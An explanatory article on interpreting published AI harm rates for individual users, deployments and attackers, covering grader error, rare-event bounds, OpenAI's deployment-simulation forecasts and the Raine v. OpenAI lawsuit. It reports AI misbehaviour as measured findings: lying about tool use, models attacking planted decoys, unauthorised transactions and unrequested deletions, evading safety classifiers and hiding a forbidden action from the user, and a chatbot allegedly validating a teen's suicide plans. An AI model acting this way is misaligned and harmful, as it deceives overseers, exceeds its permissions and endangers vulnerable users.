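# What AI Harm Rates Say About Individual Users, Specific Deployments and Targeted Attackers

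## What an AI harm rate counts, and how it converts to one person's risk

An AI harm rate is the share of counted units (messages, conversations, users, tests or attacks) in which a defined bad outcome occurred. A typical example is the number of chatbot replies per 100,000 that gave unsafe help with self-harm. AI developers publish these rates in system cards, which report a model's safety tests at release, and in research papers and blog posts about products already in use.

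Most of these figures are population-level statistics, meaning averages over many users or interactions, so they suit questions about populations. A regulator can use one to check whether a new model does worse than the old one, and a company can use one to estimate how many crisis conversations to expect next week. But people also use them to ask about single cases, such as a parent asking about one child or a bank asking about its own customer-service bot. The arithmetic for applying an average to a single case is easy, but the assumptions it requires often fail.

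### The parts of a harm rate

Every harm rate has a unit, an outcome, a grader and a denominator. Changing any of them can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT by OpenAI staff, reports 3.7 cases of "self-harm" per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.4. An assistant turn is one reply, and a case is a reply that gives unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, whether or not anyone came to harm. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, identified the cases by labelling only the last reply in each sampled conversation.

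The denominator, the set of units used to calculate the rate, covers only part of ChatGPT use. It includes production traffic, meaning real conversations with a released system, from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise business accounts, traffic through the programming interface (API), the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. Someone who opens a Temporary Chat because the subject is suicide is therefore not counted.

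The unit counted matters as much. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of users active in a given week and, for the same traffic, about 0.01% of messages. Both figures count signs of distress in the conversation, which the chatbot may have answered well, so neither is a harm rate in the sense of the 3.7 above. The signs are concentrated in a few users. If these users send about as many messages as everyone else, very roughly one in seven of their messages shows such signs (both figures are rounded).

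Then there is the grader, which makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write down how those mistakes enter a reported rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. On average,

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When an outcome is rare, a grader's false positives can far outnumber the real failures it catches. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and the grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. The measured rate will be about 101 per 100,000, roughly 100 times the true rate, and nearly every flag will be false. In its 2025 post, OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than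 sick ones.

The formula also limits how high the grader's false positive rate can be. If the grader flags 3.7 per 100,000, that rate cannot be much above 3.7 per 100,000, since false alarms alone would then exceed the total. It is still unknown how many of the 3.7 are false alarms and how many bad replies the grader missed. Checking against human experts would not fully settle this, because the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

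Grader error can also make models with the same failure rate appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two models both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader overcounts failures for the first model and undercounts them for the second.

### Real traffic, hard tests and attacks

Readers often confuse three kinds of published figure. A production rate comes from real traffic, like the 3.7 above. A hard-test score comes from prompts a developer chose for their difficulty. An attack success rate measures how often deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave succeed.

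Williams and colleagues report both production rates for GPT-5.4 and its results on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

| Category | Real traffic, bad replies per 100,000 | Challenging Prompts, unsafe replies | The same, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 6,700 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 21,000 |
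| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% | 0 |

No fixed factor converts one column into the other. The hard-test figure is about 350 times the production rate for self-harm and about 60 times for sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing, the production rate is higher, because the model passed every hard prompt but about 11 in 100,000 of its replies in real traffic broke the rules.

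OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI also runs those tests without the product's system-level safeguards. It advises against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The unit graded also varies within the card, since OpenAI grades the model's final response in the standard tests but every message the model sends in a set of simulated mental-health conversations.

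A hard-test score is useful for comparing models that took the same test, but it is a poor forecast of how often things go wrong. It may still be relevant to a person in crisis, whose messages probably resemble the hard prompts more than the average request. The production rate understates that person's risk because it includes millions of ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, and the test score overstates it because the test was built from prompts on which models had already failed.

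Attack success rates have yet another denominator, which does not include ordinary users. The Astra card reports a test of prompt injection, in which someone tries to turn an AI agent against its user's wishes by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The security firm Gray Swan supplied 1,810 curated attacks. OpenAI estimates the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rises with the number of tries an attacker gets. The chance that an attacker hijacks a given user's agent also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack, which the test does not measure.

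### From one message to one year

Converting a rate per message into a risk per person takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the chance that a single message ends badly. The chance that it goes well is 1 − *p*, the chance that *n* messages in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one bad outcome is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A harm rate that looks negligible per message can add up to a noticeable risk over a year. If the rate is 1 per 100,000 messages, a user who sends 20 messages a day, or 7,300 a year, has a 0.99999^7,300 chance that all of them go well. That is about 93%, which leaves about a 7% chance of at least one harm.

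This calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that bad replies are independent, so one doesn't make another more or less likely. This assumption fits conversations poorly, because a chat that has gone wrong may keep going wrong. If bad replies always came in runs of ten, the rate per message would still be 1 in 100,000, but the user's chance of getting any during the year would drop to about 0.7%, and anyone who did get one would get ten.

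The other assumption, that *p* is the same for everybody, leads to larger errors. Suppose all users send the same number of messages, but all the harm falls on 0.1% of them and everyone else's risk is zero. For the overall rate to stay at 1 in 100,000 messages, the rate for those users must be 1 in 100. At 20 messages a day, each of them has an 18% chance of at least one harm on any given day, and is nearly certain to have one within a month.

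With a million users, both versions produce 73,000 harmful messages a year. If risk is uniform, these messages reach about 70,000 people, nearly all of them once or twice, but if it is concentrated, they reach 1,000 people about 73 times each. Because the headline rate is the same, a developer who samples messages at random and reports only the total cannot tell which version is true. Statisticians call differences in risk between users, settings or queries heterogeneity of risk.

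If all users send the same number of messages, an average rate of 1 in 100,000 means that at most 0.1% of them can face a rate of 1 in 100 or worse. Provided the messages are independent, uneven risk can only lower the share of users who meet at least one harm (from 7% to 0.1% in the example), because repeat harms to the same person don't add to that share. The 7% is therefore an upper limit on the share of users harmed, but not on any particular user's risk.

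An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows the same effect with prompts rather than people. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings and drew 49 replies to each prompt under each setting. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time on average under nearly all the settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. At low temperatures, the successes came from a few prompts, and most others had practically no chance of succeeding. Higher temperatures gave many of those others a small chance on each try, which becomes much larger over 49 tries. The single-try average hardly changed, so it did not reveal this increase.

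### When no failures appear

Some published rates are zero, but the true rate may be higher. Surgeons faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some of them reported series of operations without a single death or even a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula from the statistician Hanley, now known as the rule of three. If no failure occurs in *N* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*N*, for *N* above 30.

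The derivation uses the conversion formula in reverse. The chance of seeing no failures in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, the left-hand side is close to −*Np*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*. If the failure rate were higher than that, *N* trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

The upper limit depends on the chance of error allowed. For no events in 1,000 cases, the rule of three allows 5% and gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, allows 2.5% and gets 0.37%. He also calculates how large a sample must be to have a good chance of catching a rare event. For an event that happens once in 100 trials, it takes 229 trials to have a 90% chance of seeing it.

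At the scale of chatbot traffic, these tests must be very large. To bound a rate at 1 in 100,000, a tester needs 300,000 messages without a failure. Rarer failures require even more. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula, the chance that it would is about 10%.

The rule of three also assumes independent trials, and messages from the same user are not independent. In the concentrated example, a tester might read a full year of messages from each of 300 randomly chosen users, 2.19 million messages in all, and find nothing wrong. Applying the rule to messages would put the rate below 0.14 per 100,000, when the true rate is 1 per 100,000, about seven times higher. The sample amounts to only 300 trials for this purpose, because the harm is concentrated in the vulnerable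 0.1% of users. There is a 74% chance that the sample includes none of them, so the tester will usually find nothing and underestimate the rate.

The bound applies only to the population that was sampled. Finding no harm in a sample of adults' conversations puts no limit on the rate for teenagers, and finding none in ChatGPT traffic puts no limit on the rate in another company's product built on the same model.

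### One person, several rates

One way to estimate a person's risk is to use the observed rate of harm among similar people instead of the rate among everyone. That group is called the reference class. Choosing it is difficult because everyone belongs to many groups.

In an invented example, a 17-year-old uses a chatbot mostly for homework but has lately begun to write to it about self-harm in long, late-night conversations. The harm rate per 100,000 messages is 1 for all users, 0.2 for people who mostly do homework, 3 for users under 18, and 40 for people who have long conversations about self-harm. At 7,300 messages a year, the conversion formula gives this teenager a yearly risk of 7%, 1.4%, 20% or 95%, depending on which group's rate is used, and all four rates may be accurate for their groups.

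Most people would choose the last one because it uses the most relevant fact about the teenager, but narrower groups provide less data for estimating a rate. Seventeen-year-olds who mostly do homework and also write about self-harm at night might account for only a few hundred messages in a sample. By the rule of three, 300 messages without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether any single reference class is the right one.

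### Estimates and guarantees

All the figures so far are estimates. Each uses a sample to describe, with some margin of error, the population from which the sample was drawn. The 3/*N* bound is also an estimate, not a guarantee. It applies to an average rate, and the method used to calculate it sometimes gives a bound that is too low.

A guarantee is a bound that holds across a stated range of conditions, and an individual guarantee holds for a given person, deployment or case, not just on average. The bound can be above zero. For example, "No user faces more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of this in a year" would be an individual guarantee, and a single user with a higher chance would make it false. An average of 1 in 1,000 can still be correct when many users face a higher chance, as long as others face a low enough one.

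The Astra system card illustrates the difference. OpenAI planted decoy targets in the infrastructure around some very hard hacking exercises to test whether a model that could not solve its task would cheat by attacking the decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in the real world, because the test involved two planted services in one unusual kind of task. Six days after publishing the card, the company revised it to state such limits explicitly.

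Guarantees usually come from how a system is built, with measurement in a supporting role. In OpenAI's deliberately adversarial workplace tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions 4.3% of the time, even with instructions about when to ask the user for approval. That figure is an estimate that applies only to those tests. If a company gives its agent no route to any payment system, the agent cannot buy anything for any user, however unusual the request, for as long as no route exists. Very few of the harms that people worry about in a chatbot can be ruled out this way. For example, nobody knows how to make a model unable to give a desperate person a bad answer while leaving it able to talk.

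For most harms, we can only estimate the risk in a single case. For a vulnerable user, the estimate's usefulness depends on how far their risk is from the average and whether anyone has measured a group of similar people. For a deployment, it depends on whether a figure from one configuration and one group of users also applies to the product that a deployer (an organisation that builds a model into its own product or workflow) actually runs. For a targeted attack, it depends on what a success rate implies when the attacker chooses the attempts and can keep making them.

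## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT traffic

The figure of 3.7 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 comes from OpenAI's Deployment Simulation project. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI forecasts how often the model will misbehave in ChatGPT, then checks the forecast against real traffic after release. The results are population-level statistics made with unusual care, and Williams and colleagues report the method's failures as well as its successes. This makes the results a good test of how much one user or one company can learn from a rate. OpenAI published a shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, in June 2026.

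### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps. The researchers first pick user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model and delete everything after each chosen message. The unreleased model then writes a new reply to each shortened conversation. Users never receive these replies, so bad ones don't harm anyone.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track, and the researchers add any that matter to their list of categories. In the fourth step, a grading model follows fixed instructions to label the replies for each category, and the share it flags is the forecast. Once the model is in use, the researchers run the same grader over its real traffic and compare the two rates.

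Unlike hard-test prompts, replayed ordinary conversations sample requests in roughly the proportions in which people make them. They also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and such clues might change its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and about 99% or more of those from conventional tests.

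The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracks 20 categories, of which eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as help with self-harm, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing web search results. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. For GPT-5.4, they registered their final predictions before looking at the outcomes.

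The freeze was not entirely strict. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing its forecasts with, and correcting each one made its own method look worse.

### Hits and misses

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The worst errors are roughly ten times larger.

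Williams and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts in 27 cases, covering nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

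Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the test could not predict any change in that category. Without extremism, the hard prompts would score 7 out of 10, against 9 out of 10. The changes in extremism are also based on very few replies. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 is about four replies in a sample of 200,000.

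A simpler method proved harder to beat, which was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study found no overall gain. Some of the forecasts, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
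|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The method worked best for lies about tools, in the first row. Their rate tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, while using the old rate as the forecast would have missed the increase. The method worked worst for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was for a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

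The last three rows matter most for vulnerable users, and in all three the previous model's rate was closer than the forecast to the real rate. "Emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, and "mental health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The forecast for emotional reliance was slightly below the old rate, but the real rate was two and a half times the old one. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because a rate of 32.1 means more than 200 such replies in the 700,000 conversations sampled. The self-harm forecast, by contrast, rests on only about 11 replies, if the researchers replayed all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so chance alone could explain the gap between 5.5 and 3.7.

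The overall comparison with the old rates provides little information about these categories. It scores each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, so an error in a common category counts far more than one in a rare category. Fabricated facts changed the total score about 700 times as much as self-harm did. A developer could therefore improve its overall score while getting worse at forecasting replies that endanger people.

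### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. With the same model and conversations, a perfect simulation would reproduce the rate measured in production, so they call any gap environment error. To isolate the effect of changed conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' openings with its replies to openings from GPT-5.2's users. Both sets of replies use the same simulation, so the difference comes from the prompts.

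Environment error caused most of the large misses, probably including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference. Web searches and other tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on the state of the world when they are used.

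This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will type. But the small prompt error comes from one product whose successive models worked in much the same way. The researchers warn that the method may not work as well if a new model is suddenly much more capable.

In the typical misbehaviour category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) during those weeks may explain some of this. The measured rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March 2026, so someone who used ChatGPT in another month may have faced a different average.

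### Who has no estimate

Each exclusion from OpenAI's sample leaves somebody without a figure.

| Traffic left out | Who has no estimate |
|---|---|
| Temporary Chats | People who want to keep a crisis or an illness out of their chat history |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Employers whose staff use ChatGPT through a business account |
| The API | Companies that build their own products on the model, and those companies' customers |
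| Codex | Programmers who let an agent edit files and run commands |
| Conversations with attached files | Someone who uploads a blood test or a contract and asks what it means |
| Users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | People who are careful about privacy, perhaps because of what they discuss |
| Models outside the "Thinking" series, which reasons before answering | Users whose questions go to another model |

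The missing rates could be higher or lower than the published ones. Staff at an accounting firm probably ask about self-harm less often than the public does, and users of a companion app built on the API may ask about it more often. Neither company can work out its own rate from the ChatGPT figure. A deployer would do better to grade a sample of its own conversations.

Even for people whose conversations are in the sample, the rate misses harm that builds up over many replies, each acceptable by itself, because the grader labels only one reply per conversation. The simulation also stops after one reply. If a new model is warmer than the old one, its users may confide in it more over the following weeks, but the replayed openings still contain the old model's replies. This might hurt the forecasts for emotional reliance in particular, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement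 when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments.

The researchers also removed account identifiers before the analysis. This protects users, but nobody can group the flagged replies by user to see whether a few users received most of them.

OpenAI also says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of that size would probably contain no example of a fault that occurs once in 400,000 messages. Yet a person who sends 20 messages a day would have about a 1.8% chance of encountering that fault within a year, if the risk is the same for everyone. Estimating such low rates requires statistical extrapolation or a deliberate search for the fault. OpenAI describes the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, "not a replacement".

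The audit can detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they are even more common. It found none in real GPT-5.4 traffic, and the researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. Their calculation assumes that the audit would detect any fault that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this is one case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had been running it then.

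### What outsiders can do with public conversations

These forecasts depend on private logs. Williams and colleagues tested how accurately an outside auditor could forecast without them, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their transcripts. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data.

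That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. An auditor without access to OpenAI's records can use them to tell roughly which faults are common in ChatGPT and which are rare. Predicting which of two models will have the lower rate in a category is harder. The WildChat method was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Outside auditors usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, and some categories of misbehaviour, such as fabricated facts, depend on what the model thought before it answered. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), adds two older models and finds a similarly modest increase in average error,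 although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The bigger weakness is the kind of conversation in the WildChat sample. About two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools than for the rest. A company can learn almost nothing from this data about how often an agent will misreport its work, and little about a user who has been talking to the same chatbot for months.

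Public conversations allow comparisons between developers, who cannot share their logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two rankings of those models almost matched. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or only because both methods mostly pick up common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. Only OpenAI's models have been checked against real traffic, so the absolute rates for the other companies' models remain untested.

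### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since used the method in its release documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts that 8.6 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would break the company's harassment policy. It also predicts that, compared with GPT-5.5, disallowed sexual content will rise by 40% and bad mental-health replies will fall by about 40%. It gives no such forecasts for the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, and the sample excludes conversations that include images or other media.

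The card improves on the earlier study by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so flaws in the simulation affect both and partly cancel out. This makes the predicted changes more trustworthy than the predicted levels. However, OpenAI used a lenient test of statistical significance and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten categories, such a test would flag about one change by chance.

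The levels are difficult to compare from one document to the next because OpenAI changed its simulation pipeline. Between the GPT-5.4 study and the July card, the harassment rate fell sevenfold (from 63.4 to 8.6 per 100,000) and the rate of bad mental-health replies roughly quadrupled (from 5.2 to about 20), but these differences may not reflect real changes in behaviour. OpenAI says the pipeline change also kept it from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. That release therefore has no usable scorecard, although Williams and colleagues had called for "forecasts with post-release scorecards" in a forum post about the method.

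The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra applies the simulation to OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Researchers replayed 54,218 past tasks, with another model imitating the tools. They counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra took such actions in 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135%). But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so the simulation seems to have been less convincing for Astra. Astra still had the lower rate when the researchers excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness.

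The Codex figures come from OpenAI's staff working on the company's own code, under its rules and monitoring, so they do not establish the misbehaviour rate for outside programmers. OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety for external users.

Anthropic publishes a figure with a similar limitation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, the model fetched a web page with a command its instructions had forbidden and did not tell the user. The card gives the same ceiling for answers that misrepresented how the model reached them.

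The denominator of this rate is Anthropic's internal traffic, including some test transcripts, rather than customer traffic. The behaviour comes from earlier versions of the model as well as the final one. Unlike OpenAI's forecasts, the figure is an upper limit on what Anthropic's monitoring caught, and the card does not give the number of completions monitored.

The figure also doesn't convert easily into a risk per task. Fewer than 0.01% means less than 1 in 10,000, but an agent may produce hundreds of outputs in one job. If a completion is a single output and a job takes 200 of them, a rate just under 0.01% would allow an incident in as many as 2% of jobs, assuming incidents were independent. Anthropic also reports "fewer than 0.01%" for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, though for a somewhat different set of behaviours. Both statements could be correct even if one model's true rate were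 ten times the other's.

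## ChatGPT users in crisis: the company's figures and the death of Adam Raine

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users were in danger by looking for signs of a mental-health crisis in their conversations. That number cannot be worked out from the rate of bad replies. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage meant many people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
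|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the rows overlap. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to millions of people whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. In the table, that group is between 1.2 million and 2.4 million people, depending on the overlap.

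The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Many of the messages therefore probably come from people whom the user figure leaves out. Dividing the message figure by the user figure gives about a third, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of these users' messages that show suicidal signs.

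The figures also cover only a single week. If the same people showed explicit signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million, or nearly 8% of users. The actual total is presumably between the two, but OpenAI gives no yearly figure.

### The probability that OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI published the share of ChatGPT users in crisis and several measures of improvement, but not the share of replies to those users that fell short of its standard. Someone in crisis, or that person's family, would want to know the missing figure. By OpenAI's standard, a good reply recognises the distress, calms the conversation and points the person towards human help, such as the 988 crisis line, which people in the United States can call or text at any hour.

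OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut substandard replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. These reductions are relative, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one reply a week, the first case would leave 42,000 substandard replies a week and the second 420.

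The other measure is a score on hard tests. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. On the psychosis and mania test, the score rose from 27% to 92%. As with OpenAI's other hard tests, the 9% failure rate on the suicide test doesn't measure how often the model fails an ordinary person in crisis.

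Other published rates give only a very rough estimate of the missing probability. GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000, and about 50 in 100,000 messages show suicidal signs, so perhaps 7% of the replies to such messages are unsafe. That figure could easily be several times too high or too low, because the two rates come from different models and months and use different definitions, and both graders make mistakes.

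A high success rate per reply can still leave a large risk of failure over a long conversation. Suppose ChatGPT replied well to people in crisis 99% of the time. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 replies would be about 40% (1 − 0.99^50). Lowering that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 replies. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 15,000 replies to people in crisis without a failure, which is far more than OpenAI's test contains.

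OpenAI also reports "over 95% reliability" in a set of especially difficult long conversations, without saying whether it measured whole conversations or individual replies. If 95% of the conversations went well, one in 20 failed. If 95% of the replies were good and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 92% chance of at least one bad reply.

### Finding the users at risk

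To protect people in crisis, a company has to find them among hundreds of millions of other users. Suppose an automated filter flags 90% of the users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 show such signs, and the filter catches 1,350 of them. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500, so only about 12% of the flagged users show these signs.

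A company could demand more than one flag before it acts. If each further flag were independent of the ones before it, the results would be:

| Flags required | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed | Others flagged | Share of flagged users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 2 | 1,215 | 285 | 100 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,094 | 406 | 1 | 99.9% |

Requiring repeated flags removes most false alarms but misses more people who need help. In practice it removes fewer false alarms than the table shows, because the same harmless activity can set off the filter repeatedly. A crime novelist or a psychiatric nurse might be flagged every working day.

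How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what it does in response to a flag. Showing a helpline number to nine people who don't need it does little harm. Calling the parents of a teenager who was writing a short story could do serious harm, and might lead the teenager to hide things from the chatbot too.

The 1.2 million figure itself comes from such a detector. If OpenAI's final count wrongly included 0.1% of all users, 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly.

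OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about which replies were bad. If every reply had one right verdict and each clinician erred independently at the same rate, each would have been right roughly 85% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in judgment rather than mistakes, because therapists differ about how directly to challenge a person in distress.

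### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. The account of his conversations with ChatGPT below is theirs, taken mostly from the *First Amended Complaint* that their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco. These allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

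Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. According to his parents, the chatbot eventually discussed suicide methods with him, validated his plans and discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were. They say his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

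The parents blame OpenAI's design choices. They say early versions of ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. They allege that in May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, the model Raine used, OpenAI instructed the chatbot to give users who brought up self-harm a space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. The parents also blame GPT-4o's memory of personal details and its tendency to agree with users.

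Much of Raine's parents' case concerns what OpenAI's systems detected. Fortune (2025) reported that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. According to Tech Policy Press, the parents allege that 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Yet according to the lawsuit, as reported by Courthouse News, an image he uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, though his parents regard it as an unmistakable warning.

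OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court answer of November 2025, the company called the death a tragedy and said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

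Both sides' counts may be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, and counting the good replies doesn't show what effect the bad ones had.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards were less effective in long conversations, according to the news report *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. This weakness is relevant to heavy users like Raine. If failures become more likely as a conversation goes on, a rate averaged over all replies understates the risk to the people who talk to the chatbot most.

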